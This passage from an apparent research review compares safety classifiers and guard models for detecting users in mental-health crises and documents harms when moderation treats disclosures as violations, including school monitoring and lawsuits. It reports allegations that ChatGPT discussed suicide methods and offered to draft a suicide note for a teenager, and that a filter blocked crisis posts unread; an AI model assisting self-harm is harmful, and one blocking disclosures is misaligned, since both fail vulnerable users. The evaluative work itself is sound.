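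Nelson and colleagues then tried all three systems on 794 messages that people had written, taken from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset and focused on suicide and self-harm. The gap narrowed a great deal:

| | Crises found, Verily's messages | False alarms, Verily's messages | Crises found, Aegis | False alarms, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |
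| OpenAI | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |

On the Aegis messages, Verily's filter still found the most crises. It also raised the most false alarms, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. NVIDIA had trained its model on some of these messages, which probably inflated the model's result.

Before the test, two clinicians reviewed the Aegis labels and changed 55 of them, or 6.9%. They moved 26 messages from "safe" to "unsafe" and 29 the other way. NVIDIA's model missed 9.3% of the crises, so errors were nearly as common in the labels as in the classifier's results, and a difference of a few points between two products means little.

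Even after the clinicians' corrections, a classifier could score well on this test without being able to tell a request for a self-harm method from a disclosure of self-injury. Nelson and colleagues counted an "unsafe" message as a crisis, and both kinds of message could be "unsafe" under Aegis's single self-harm category.

### Victims of violence and people with violent thoughts

*CRADLE Bench* covers users whom someone else is hurting, which neither Krishnan and colleagues' levels nor the Aegis messages do. Its 600 test posts come from Reddit forums on rape, harassment, domestic violence, self-harm and suicide, and from more general ones on depression and loneliness. Psychologists and a social worker labelled each post for seven kinds of crisis and marked each crisis as past or ongoing. Unlike Krishnan and colleagues' "Attempt" level, this second label separates someone who survived an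 attempt years ago from someone who is in danger now.

The labels apply only to the poster's own experiences, so a post about a friend's violent husband is labelled "no crisis" unless the poster is also in crisis.

The researchers tested 15 language models on these posts. GPT-5 did best, with a macro F1 of 0.816, and a majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.844. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.483. The guard model that Nelson and colleagues tested is NVIDIA's safety-trained version of that same Llama model, and many other guard models are about as small, because they have to check every message quickly. The safety training means the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that small models make these distinctions poorly.

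Models applied the child abuse label too often. GPT-5 found 78% of the real cases of ongoing abuse, but only 54% of the cases it labelled as ongoing abuse were real. The clinicians used this label only when the abuser was an adult, and they labelled sexual contact between children of similar ages as harassment or rape. Models tended to label any sexual incident involving a child as abuse. Both labels indicate that a child may need help, but a service that reports suspected abusers could easily accuse the wrong person. Models also confused passive with active suicidal thoughts, as they did on Krishnan and colleagues' posts.

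Gemini gave no answer for 14 of the 600 posts because a filter for prohibited content blocked them. The filter reacted to the content of the posts and so prevented Gemini from checking whether their authors needed help. Gemini's published scores leave out these 14 posts, so they overstate how many cases it would catch in practice.

Clinicians don't always agree on these cases either. In the third round of labelling, two experts agreed perfectly on ongoing rape and on ongoing active suicidal thoughts. Their agreement on ongoing domestic violence was 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers later asked a psychologist to review 131 test posts on which GPT and Claude had disagreed with the human label. The review probably corrected labelling mistakes, but it also favours those two models, because nobody rechecked posts where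 the models agreed with a mistaken label.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) counts violent thoughts as a mental health crisis, alongside suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe anxiety, substance abuse and risk-taking. One of its examples is "I imagine hurting people and it scares me." A classifier with a general "violence" category could flag this as a threat. In the paper's scheme, the best reply acknowledges the user's distress, checks whether anyone is in immediate danger and encourages professional help.

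The category "violent thoughts" covers both fantasies of revenge and unwanted thoughts that frighten the person who has them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that the frightening thoughts may come from anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A chatbot that receives only the category label would still have to find out which kind of thought the user has.

There is little evidence on how well models recognise violent thoughts. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues combined 239,606 user inputs from 12 public datasets and discarded the few existing labels because many were wrong. Four experts labelled a sample of 206 inputs and agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the experts' labels slightly better than the experts' labels matched one another, so the researchers used the model to label the main test set of 2,044 inputs. It labelled 21 of them as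 containing violent thoughts, but no expert checked the test set's labels.

The experts disagreed most about anxiety. When one expert called a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. If experts can't agree whether a message shows a crisis, the best score a classifier can get against any one expert's labels will be low.

A company that compares these results also has to check what each test counts as risk:

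| Test | Suicide or self-harm | Someone else hurting the user | User's thoughts of hurting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | Suicide | No | No |
| Nelson and colleagues, Verily's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *CRADLE Bench* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

### Guard models with clinical definitions

Some newer guard models let developers write their own categories, so they can screen for users at risk instead of relying on the model maker's list. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They work for the digital health company Sword Health and had trained their own classifiers for the same task.

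Their taxonomy has three categories: safe, self-harm and harm to others. "Safe" is meant clinically and includes symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts, accounts of past trauma with no current sign of risk, and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work". Ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot. Three other psychologists, who could see the earlier conversation, labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages and judged about 42 (3.7%) unsafe.

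Farinhas and colleagues gave the definitions and some examples to two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They measured how many safe messages each model would flag with its threshold set low enough to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. The last column converts their percentages into approximate numbers of messages.

| Guard model | Safe messages flagged | Out of about 1,092 |
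|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 71.3% | 779 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.6% | 72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 82.2% | 898 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 8.4% | 92 |
| MindGuard, 4B | 4.1% | 45 |
| MindGuard, 8B | 3.1% | 34 |

The larger general-purpose models did fairly well. With the clinical definitions, Llama Guard 3 8B passed more than nine in ten safe disclosures and flagged most of the dangerous messages. This fits Krishnan and colleagues' finding that much of the difficulty comes from what people ask a model to look for. The smaller general-purpose models were unusable at this setting. The 20B model's poor result may be partly due to how Farinhas and colleagues extracted its score, since a model that reasons before answering often gives its label a probability close to 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold.

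MindGuard did best, but its own makers designed the test. The test had only about 42 unsafe messages, so a single message changes the detection rate by more than two percentage points. The comparison also combines self-harm and harm to others into one "unsafe" class. It therefore doesn't show whether a guard model can tell a suicidal user from one who threatens somebody, which was the reason for having separate categories.

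The definitions don't separate risk from rule-breaking either. "Self-harm" includes questions about methods, and "harm to others" includes both direct threats and the abuse of a child or other dependant. A therapist would want to know about all of these, but a general chatbot company would also have to judge whether the user had broken a rule. An adult who describes being beaten at home doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

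In another experiment, Farinhas and colleagues had a language model play patients who began with ordinary worries and later revealed a crisis. Without a classifier, a chatbot based on the model GLM-4.6 carried on as normal in 25.1% of the conversations. When the smaller MindGuard model alerted the chatbot to unsafe messages, this fell to 7.6%, a 70% reduction. The best general-purpose guard model reduced these failures by 44%. The difference between the two models in missed crises was therefore fairly large, although they had differed only slightly in false alarms on the first test.

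### Invented messages, forum posts and real conversations

Researchers can invent as many test messages as they need, including ones about rare and dangerous situations, without exposing anyone's private life. But these messages mostly test the kinds of crisis that the writer thought of. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, for example, describes a small classifier trained by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open-source safety tools. The classifier got an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples. On a smaller set of indirect and coded messages that people had written by hand, it found about 89% of the cases.

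Forum posts contain real people's words, including slang and long, confused stories that few researchers would invent. But people who post on a suicide forum have chosen a place where everyone knows the subject, so they may explain themselves more openly than they would to a homework chatbot.

The forum a post comes from is also a poor guide to whether its author is in danger. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a screening system, based on the Columbia scale, on 250 Reddit posts. The system missed 10% of the posts from r/SuicideWatch and flagged about 23% of those from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, which are labelled safe in the dataset. Some of the flagged posts may show real risk, because people with depression also write about suicide outside suicide forums, and some of the missed posts may be from worried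 friends, who also post on r/SuicideWatch. *CRADLE Bench* avoided this problem because clinicians read each post.

Only conversations from a working service show what its users write and what happens after a message is flagged. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues used a classifier on patients' messages at a large American telehealth provider so that patients in crisis would get a faster reply. The classifier filtered messages by keyword and then applied a basic statistical model.

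In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The chatbot itself can respond to signs of risk, and a separate classifier reads only the user's messages. When the classifier confirms a risk of suicide or self-injury, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The user gets no warning or penalty, and the chatbot can continue the conversation if the danger is in the past.

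Stamatis and colleagues had a language model check each conversation four times to find cases the classifier had missed. The model flagged 800 conversations, of which the classifier had already caught 456. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. Nobody checked the 456, so the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800, and fewer if some of the 456 were false alarms.

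In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources anyway. The other three users had all talked about self-injury and got no resources in that conversation, though one had received them a week earlier.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. That rate makes the system look better than the evidence supports, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which psychologists found no risk and 456 that they didn't read. In the 80 conversations where psychologists confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed, the chatbot failed 3 times, or nearly 4%.

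The language model could have missed cases too, so clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what either system had flagged. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because six out of six is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. A larger random sample would give a firmer answer, but at one case per hundred conversations, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 to find a hundred. The users had also agreed to share their data, and people who do so may write differently from others.

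Even so, the conversations contained details a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had made up a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later sent only the symbols and colours, the classifier did nothing, because the messages no longer mentioned self-harm. The chatbot recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

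## What happens when a user at risk is treated as a rule-breaker?

A misread disclosure starts to harm the user when a moderator, a school or an automated rule treats the classifier's flag as proof of an offence. The user may then have a post blocked or removed, receive a violation notice, lose an account or, at school, face discipline or the police. All these outcomes are documented, but most of the evidence comes from interviews, surveys and single cases, which show what the experience is like much better than how often a disclosure is the cause.

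### From flag to offence

Some platforms have treated users at risk as rule-breakers in their written policies. In *Does the Punishment fit the “crime”?*, Pater and Fiesler pointed out that social media companies classed self-harm and eating disorders as forms of harassment, alongside bullying, stalking and threats. People who posted about their own injuries therefore faced the same range of sanctions as someone who had threatened a stranger, from a warning to account deletion and police involvement.

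Pater and Fiesler feared that these sanctions would put more stress on people who were already unwell, but they based this on the rules and didn't measure it. They also called the harm that such posts do to the wider community "largely speculative".

Even when rules allow disclosure, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, a user at risk can still be treated as a rule-breaker if the software that applies the rules can't tell a disclosure from a request, or if every user whose post is removed gets the same violation notice.

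### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-injury

*Experiences of moderation, moderators, and moderating by online users* (Haime, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) reports on the DELVE study's interviews with 14 people who engaged with self-harm and suicide content online. Five of them described having their own content reported or blocked.

One participant wrote blog posts about depression and self-harm, and the site refused to publish one or two of them. It left them in the drafts folder without explanation, and the writer could only guess that it banned certain keywords. Another participant kept a private record of their self-harm on Instagram and used the posts to remember how they had felt in hard times. Instagram took down some of the images for "a violation" but left others up, and the participant couldn't work out what the rule was.

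A third participant wrote "what is the point?" on a forum. The moderators removed the post and sent details of support services. Despite this offer of help, the removal made the participant feel "just like a criminal". They then corrected this to feeling that they had "really done something wrong".

Help can go wrong even when it carries no hint of punishment. One participant posted a suicide note in a private support group, and the moderators replaced it with a supportive post that tagged the participant. Other members responded with a great many messages, which made the participant feel guilty and overwhelmed. Another participant wrote on Twitter that they were struggling. A stranger reported them, and they received a list of suicide hotlines, though their problem was that they couldn't afford their home.

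Fourteen volunteers can't show how common this is. The sanctions they described were also fairly mild, and the heaviest was a block on commenting on one post after an argument. None of them described losing an account because of a disclosure.

One service's guidance does allow for that. HealthUnlocked hosts anonymous online communities for people with health problems, and volunteers or charities often moderate them. HealthUnlocked's *Moderating High-Risk Content* suggests stronger action against a post as the danger to its author rises:

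| Risk | What the member has written | What the moderator does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A past or figurative mention of self-harm | Hides the post from outsiders and watches the thread |
| Medium | Continuing suicidal thoughts without immediate intent | Also adds a trigger warning and sends support information |
| High | An imminent plan or recent self-harm | Deletes the post, sends support information and alerts colleagues |

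The template message to a high-risk member is kind. It explains that anonymous advice could make an acute crisis worse and that the post could put other members at risk. But if someone "continues posting crises after repeated signposting", moderators should tell HealthUnlocked so that it can consider banning them from the whole site.

HealthUnlocked presents all this as suggestions, and the guidance gives no figures on how often a ban follows. There is a case for a ban, since an anonymous forum can't run an emergency service and its other members may be ill themselves. But the person would be banned because they are still in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past behaviour is the strongest predictor of suicide risk, so members banned for this reason are likely to be among those in most danger. They would lose their community after the services moderators recommended had not been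 enough.

### People with eating disorders

Account closures are better documented among people with eating disorders. *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020) reports interviews with 20 adults who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities on platforms including Instagram, Tumblr and Reddit.

A woman identified as Dani kept a Tumblr blog about her eating disorder and how she saw her body. She gave no tips and avoided features that would help strangers find her. An anonymous user demanded that she delete a post, without saying which one, and Tumblr then closed her account for violating its terms. She appealed but heard nothing, and never found out what had triggered the ban or whether a person or a program had made the decision. She lost the people who used to tell her she wasn't alone, and said she became depressed because she had nobody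 to talk to. She opened a new account, but now mostly reads, and gets nervous when she sees a post about eating disorders.

Another participant, Grace, posted a selfie on Instagram while she was trying to regain weight. Instagram removed it because she looked too thin, and she felt "unworthy to be seen". A photo of someone recovering from anorexia can look much like one that promotes it, so a classifier given only the picture has little chance of telling them apart.

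Removal can also destroy posts that are useful to the person who wrote them. A participant called Andrea used to reread her old posts during recovery and notice that she was having far fewer obsessive thoughts about her weight. Most of the participants hadn't saved copies of their posts elsewhere.

Feuston and colleagues also report that moderation led some people to dangerous behaviour, but the example they give shows only an urge. After Reddit banned r/ProED, a forum that many members had used for support, a former member wrote that they had been trying to recover and now felt like purging. They didn't say whether they had acted on the feeling. It is still a bad sign, since the ban was presumably meant to protect people like them.

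All 20 participants had lost content, and the study had no comparison group. People who didn't mind a removal, or were later glad of it, would have had less reason to volunteer. Some participants had belonged to communities that promote eating disorders, so the platforms were probably right about some of the violations.

### Abuse survivors and minors

Much less is known about people who disclose abuse. A survivor may need to use the same words that filters for sexual or violent content are trained to catch. Minors face a further difficulty because in many countries a sexual image of a child is illegal even if the child took it, and even if someone is using it to blackmail the child (sextortion).

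Suppose a 15-year-old shows a chatbot a picture that a blackmailer is threatening to publish and asks what to do. The upload breaks the rules of any mainstream service. A filter that recognises the image would give the same result for the victim as for the blackmailer. If the service then closed the account, the victim could also lose the blackmailer's messages, which the police might need. The fear of this happening is reasonable, but there is no good count of how often it does.

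The nearest documented cases come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district used a monitoring program called Gaggle. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a photography class whose students had to go to the principal's office because Gaggle had detected nudity. The software had already deleted the photos from the students' online storage, but some students had copies on their own devices and used them to show that the alarm was false. *Incident 1213* in the AI Incident Database records students' allegation that the software had flagged art photos as child pornography.

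These students could clear themselves because the pictures were innocent. A sextortion victim would be worse off, because the image would break the rules and no one could tell who had done wrong without knowing how it came about.

A school could do serious harm if it mistook the victim of a shared intimate image for the person who spread it, because the victim could then face the punishment meant for that person. For *Hand in hand*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, surveyed 806 teachers in 2025. Of the 119 who knew of a student sharing real intimate images without consent, 60% said the consequences included a long suspension, expulsion or a report to the police. Only 27% mentioned counselling.

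HealthUnlocked's communities are for adults, and its guidance requires moderators to report anyone they suspect is under 18, so that the company can remove the account and direct the young person to services for their age. A 16-year-old who disclosed abuse there would lose the account whatever they had written. The rule is sensible because an anonymous forum for adults is a poor place for a child in trouble, but it protects the child only if they reach those other services.

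### Unwanted thoughts of harming someone

New parents sometimes have sudden, horrifying thoughts of hurting their baby. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, these thoughts keep coming back, and a parent may avoid being alone with the child for fear of acting on them. Clinicians generally treat such thoughts as a symptom of anxiety and not, on their own, as a sign that the parent is dangerous. Research has found that unwanted thoughts of harming the baby are common among new mothers. It hasn't found that mothers who have them are more likely to hurt their child, though it relies largely on what mothers report about themselves. Clinicians worry much more if the parent is losing touch with reality, as in postpartum psychosis, or no longer finds the thought repellent.

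When a frightened parent writes about their fear of harming their child, a safety classifier may detect only the words "hurting my baby". The possible consequences are more serious than for talk of suicide, because reviewers who find a plan to harm others may ban the user or involve the police, as at OpenAI. A careful reviewer should recognise that the parent has no plan, but the parent can't know that this will happen when deciding whether to write the message.

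Wang, Wang and Li (2026), in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*, describe a prototype for people who are pregnant or have recently given birth. Its safety rules cover suicidal thoughts, self-harm, loss of control and harm to an infant or others. If the estimated risk is moderate or high, the system replaces the chatbot's reply with fixed safety text and prompts to contact a person. It estimates risk from both the user's words and their voice and uses the higher estimate, so a user can't lower the risk level by sounding calm.

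The rules make exceptions for exaggeration, negated statements, quotations, talk about other people and commercial idioms, but not for unwanted thoughts. A parent who finally described such a thought could therefore receive a stock message instead of an answer. The message wouldn't be a punishment, and fixed text may be safer than what a chatbot would improvise. But a parent who already fears being a monster could easily take the message as confirmation.

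The prototype handled all 233 messages in its safety test correctly, but Wang and colleagues had defined the scenarios in advance, and they warn that the result is little evidence of how it would perform with real users. There is good reason to fear that people with unwanted thoughts are punished, but so far there is very little documentation of it.

### School monitoring

American schools offer the most evidence of what can happen after a user is flagged. In *Hand in hand*, 89% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock and ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who check the flags. Two offered a crisis response in which their own staff could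 call the police.

As with Smoothwall's alert levels, the same system often serves both discipline and welfare. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 70% of teachers at monitored schools said the software was there to find breaches of school rules, and 47% said it was there to find students in a mental health crisis. More teachers also knew of students whom the software had flagged for discipline (78%) than of referrals to a counsellor or another qualified adult (54%).

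Far more teenagers break a school rule than have a crisis, so even a school that sorted its alerts perfectly would discipline more students than it referred. The higher number of disciplined students therefore doesn't show that schools were punishing students for being in distress.

The table, from CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), shows how many teachers and students at monitored schools said each consequence had happened to a student there. Students could include themselves in their answers.

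| Consequence of monitoring | Teachers, 2023 | Teachers, 2024 | Students, 2023 | Students, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble for doing something online | 52% | 49% | 42% | 45% |
| Trouble for how they reacted when confronted | 38% | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Contact from the police | 38% | 24% | 26% | 20% |

One incident that everybody in a large school has heard about can produce hundreds of yes answers, so these figures aren't rates of punishment. The survey also had no question about what the alerts concerned.

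The middle row probably comes closest to the error of treating a student at risk as a rule-breaker. When a teacher confronts a student about a worrying search, the student may panic, swear or walk out, and then get into trouble for that reaction. Students with a disability plan reported this more often than others (33% against 27%). Some of those confrontations, though, will have been about cheating or pornography rather than risk.

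In 2024, 55% of LGBTQ+ students reported getting in trouble over their online activity, compared with 41% of other students. In the 2022 survey, 46% of LGBTQ+ students reported that a counsellor or other adult had contacted them about their mental health, compared with 30% of other students. Monitoring seems to bring LGBTQ+ students both more help and more discipline. In 2024, 18% of them also said that monitoring had outed them or another student.

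Police contact has become less common. The share of teachers at monitored schools who knew of a case fell from 44% in 2022 to 24% in 2024, and CDT found no increase in 2025 in the harms it tracks. CDT campaigns against much of this monitoring, so a decline in its figures is fairly credible.

#### False alarms and arrests

Companies rarely publish false-alarm rates, but the Associated Press (AP) obtained the Lawrence district's records. Gaggle had sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One former student told the AP that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

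Alerts that are right about one time in three are respectable for a rare problem, provided that someone reads them calmly and closes the false ones. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged the chat, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the incident as "a teachable moment".

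This case shows how little time there may be for anyone to consider context once a school passes an alert to the police. Two years later, the girl was still terrified of meeting one of the officers. The school wasn't punishing a cry for help, since she hadn't disclosed anything and her mother agrees that the joke was wrong.

Police can also get involved when the alert is about a student's own safety. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 involuntary hospitalization cases followed. State law allows this for people who pose a danger to themselves or others. The purpose is to protect, and some of the 72 may be alive because of it, but the published figures don't show how many needed it. To a child, a forced examination may feel much like an arrest. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye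 that many children remember these examinations as traumatic.

Monitoring now covers students' unsent writing. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, reports that email drafts written off campus have become grounds for punishment. People write things in drafts that they would never send, including things about themselves, so a student who knows that drafts can lead to punishment has good reason not to write about distress in a school account.

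School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member defended it as a trade "for the greater good". That would be a large benefit, but O'Daffer and Bloss found very little research on whether such monitoring works, so the claim is hard to check. Even if it is true, it only supports finding students in danger and gives no reason to discipline them afterwards.

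### Punishment and the willingness to ask for help

Critics of these practices often argue that punishing people for a disclosure teaches them to keep quiet, and there are signs that it does. Dani has posted less since she lost her account. A moderator of another eating-disorder forum told Feuston and colleagues that members became wary of talking after Reddit "quarantined" the forum, hiding it from search results and putting it behind a warning screen. In *Hidden Harms*, about half of students said they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew their school was monitoring them, as did more than six in ten students with a learning difference or physical disability.

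None of this evidence measures whether people seek help. The students answered a question about being watched, and a teenager who stops writing in a school account may tell a friend or a parent instead. Dani stopped talking to strangers on Tumblr, but that doesn't mean Dani would avoid a doctor.

In the DELVE interviews, however, three participants said that heavy moderation had drawn them to a particular self-harm support group on Facebook. One admired how nicely a moderator had phrased a reminder about private messages. Two of the three were volunteer moderators there, so they were not neutral, but they complained about other sites mostly because nobody explained the rules or applied them consistently. People may accept a lot of moderation if they understand it and don't feel accused.

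None of these studies followed people whose disclosures a service had punished, and similar people whose disclosures it had left alone, to see who later spoke to a clinician, a helpline or a friend. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much punishment deters people from seeking help, though it probably deters some. Even a small effect would be a reason not to suspend a suicidal person's account, because suspension does nothing to make that person safer.

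### Protecting other readers

The better argument for removal is that it protects other people. The DELVE participant whom a stranger had reported for saying they were struggling also described following suicide videos from Twitter to another site and then, they thought, taking an overdose. They told Haime and colleagues that they wouldn't report someone for being suicidal, since that person might need to talk, but that images of suicide had no place online. Other participants wanted stricter moderation for teenagers in particular.

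Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, looked for the effect of moderation on a larger scale by comparing discussions of eating disorders on three platforms. Twitter moderated these discussions loosely, TikTok redirected searches for pro-anorexia content to sources of help, and Reddit had banned pro-anorexia forums in 2018. The data included 2.6 million tweets, about 15,000 TikTok videos and 178,000 Reddit posts. Users of all three platforms vented and received emotional support. But content that glorifies anorexia flourished on Twitter, in tight communities with few links to other users, while discussion on TikTok and Reddit was more about recovery.

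This fits the view that moderation can remove harmful content and leave support intact, but doesn't prove it, because the three platforms differ in many other ways. The researchers searched Twitter for terms such as "proana", but collected Reddit posts only from chosen forums and only from 2019 onwards, after the ban. Some people Reddit expelled may have moved to Twitter, in which case part of Reddit's improvement made Twitter worse.

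Bans can also make the remaining material worse. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) summarises research by Chancellor and colleagues on Instagram, which banned 17 tags that people used for posts promoting eating disorders. Users invented variants of the tags, and posts under the variants were more extreme and more focused on self-loathing and self-harm. The same paper cites a success, Reddit's closure of several hate forums in 2015, after which members who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. That result may not extend far to users at risk, since someone can give up posting insults more easily than an eating disorder.

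Together, these findings are decent evidence for removing posts that glorify or teach self-harm, and for using more than a list of banned words to find them. The case for removing disclosures is much weaker, and there is hardly any case for punishing their authors. HealthUnlocked's milder measures, such as trigger warnings and hiding a post from outsiders, already protect many readers without accusing anyone. One DELVE participant suggested that moderators approve posts before they appear, which would protect readers earlier.

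The argument also depends on having other readers to protect. It has little force for an image posted privately on Instagram, and even less for a draft email. A conversation between one user and a chatbot has no audience, so a company can't justify suspending someone for disclosing self-harm there on the grounds that it protects other users.

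## What happens when a user is both, and only one side is acted on?

A user who asks a chatbot for a method of suicide breaks the rules of most services and gives one of the clearest signs of being in danger. If the service acts only on the violation, it may ban the user and leave them no safer. When a user at risk is also threatening another person, acting only on the risk may mean comforting the user and doing nothing about the threat. Lawsuits against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide in California and a mass shooting in Canada have made public an unusual amount of detail about such users, though much of it is still allegation.

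### Why the two overlap

People who are thinking about suicide look for information about it, so a forbidden question about self-harm is much more likely than an average message to come from someone in danger. Asking for a method violates Anthropic's policy and is a sign of risk under the clinical definitions that Farinhas and colleagues used. Requests for help hiding self-injury are similar, because the user has usually already been injured.

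The connection is weaker for violence. Most people in a mental health crisis threaten nobody, and a service that treated despair as a warning of violence would treat many of them unfairly. But some people who plan to kill others also plan to die. The killers in two of the cases below took their own lives, and a man in a third had recently left a mental health facility. These cases come from lawsuits, which follow the worst outcomes, so they can't show how often a mental health crisis and violence occur together.

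A user might write, "If she leaves me I'll kill her and then myself." OpenAI's moderation service can flag a message under several categories at once, so it could flag both the threat and the suicidal intent. This message needs both human review and a supportive reply, so a routing rule that allows only one response would leave one of them out.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, say in the *First Amended Complaint* that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. If so, he was at risk and was also asking for things that OpenAI's rules forbid.

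The lawyers say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. On the morning he died, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which scored 0%.

A service that acted only on scores above 90% would have responded to 23 messages and ignored the other 354. The weekly count was a much better warning than any single score, but a service has to choose to add up flags by user. The score for the photograph shows how little a classifier may detect in an image without the conversation around it.

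The lawyers present these numbers as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected at the time, but they attribute the photograph's score to the Moderation API, the tool OpenAI offers to outside developers. The numbers may therefore differ from those produced inside ChatGPT. The 377 flags also may not all be violations, since some of the messages may have been permitted disclosures.

#### What followed the flags

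Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with the teenager, although the company could have ended conversations or sent messages to human reviewers. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If both accounts are true, the system kept repeating the same protective response while the danger grew.

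Fortune (2025) reports a similar criticism from Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Mehrotra says doctors can hold a patient against their will in an emergency, while chatbots mostly put the responsibility back on the person by telling them to call a hotline.

The parents' lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have ended the discussions. They say it refused outright to talk about self-harm until OpenAI changed its instructions in May 2024. The new instructions told it to give users a space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers call this an "unresolvable contradiction" and say OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product.

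The instructions don't seem contradictory. A chatbot can refuse to discuss a method and keep talking to the person who asked, which is roughly what a user who is both at risk and breaking a rule needs. Ending the conversation may also make a suicidal person feel rejected. If the lawyers' account of the chats is right, ChatGPT kept talking but failed to refuse.

They also cite OpenAI's later tests of GPT-4o, the model he used. By their reading, it scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts and 73.5% in longer conversations.

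#### Misuse as a defence

In its November 2025 reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also attributed the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", and argued that he had broken terms that forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the reply "disturbing" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer and objected to the argument that Adam himself had violated the terms.

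He may well have broken the rules. But by the family's account, OpenAI never enforced them against him while he was alive, and raised them only when his parents sued. That looks bad, although companies routinely plead every defence they have, and arguing in court about who caused a death is different from deciding how to moderate a user.

OpenAI's other arguments also rely on what he disclosed. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and felt ignored. This may show that others missed the danger, but it also shows that ChatGPT had received a very clear description of it.

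Outsiders can't yet check either side's version. OpenAI says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped the case with 12 others early that year. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a service or a product, and classing it as a product would bring stricter liability. The court has not yet made findings on the allegations about the moderation scores or on the misuse defence.

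### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

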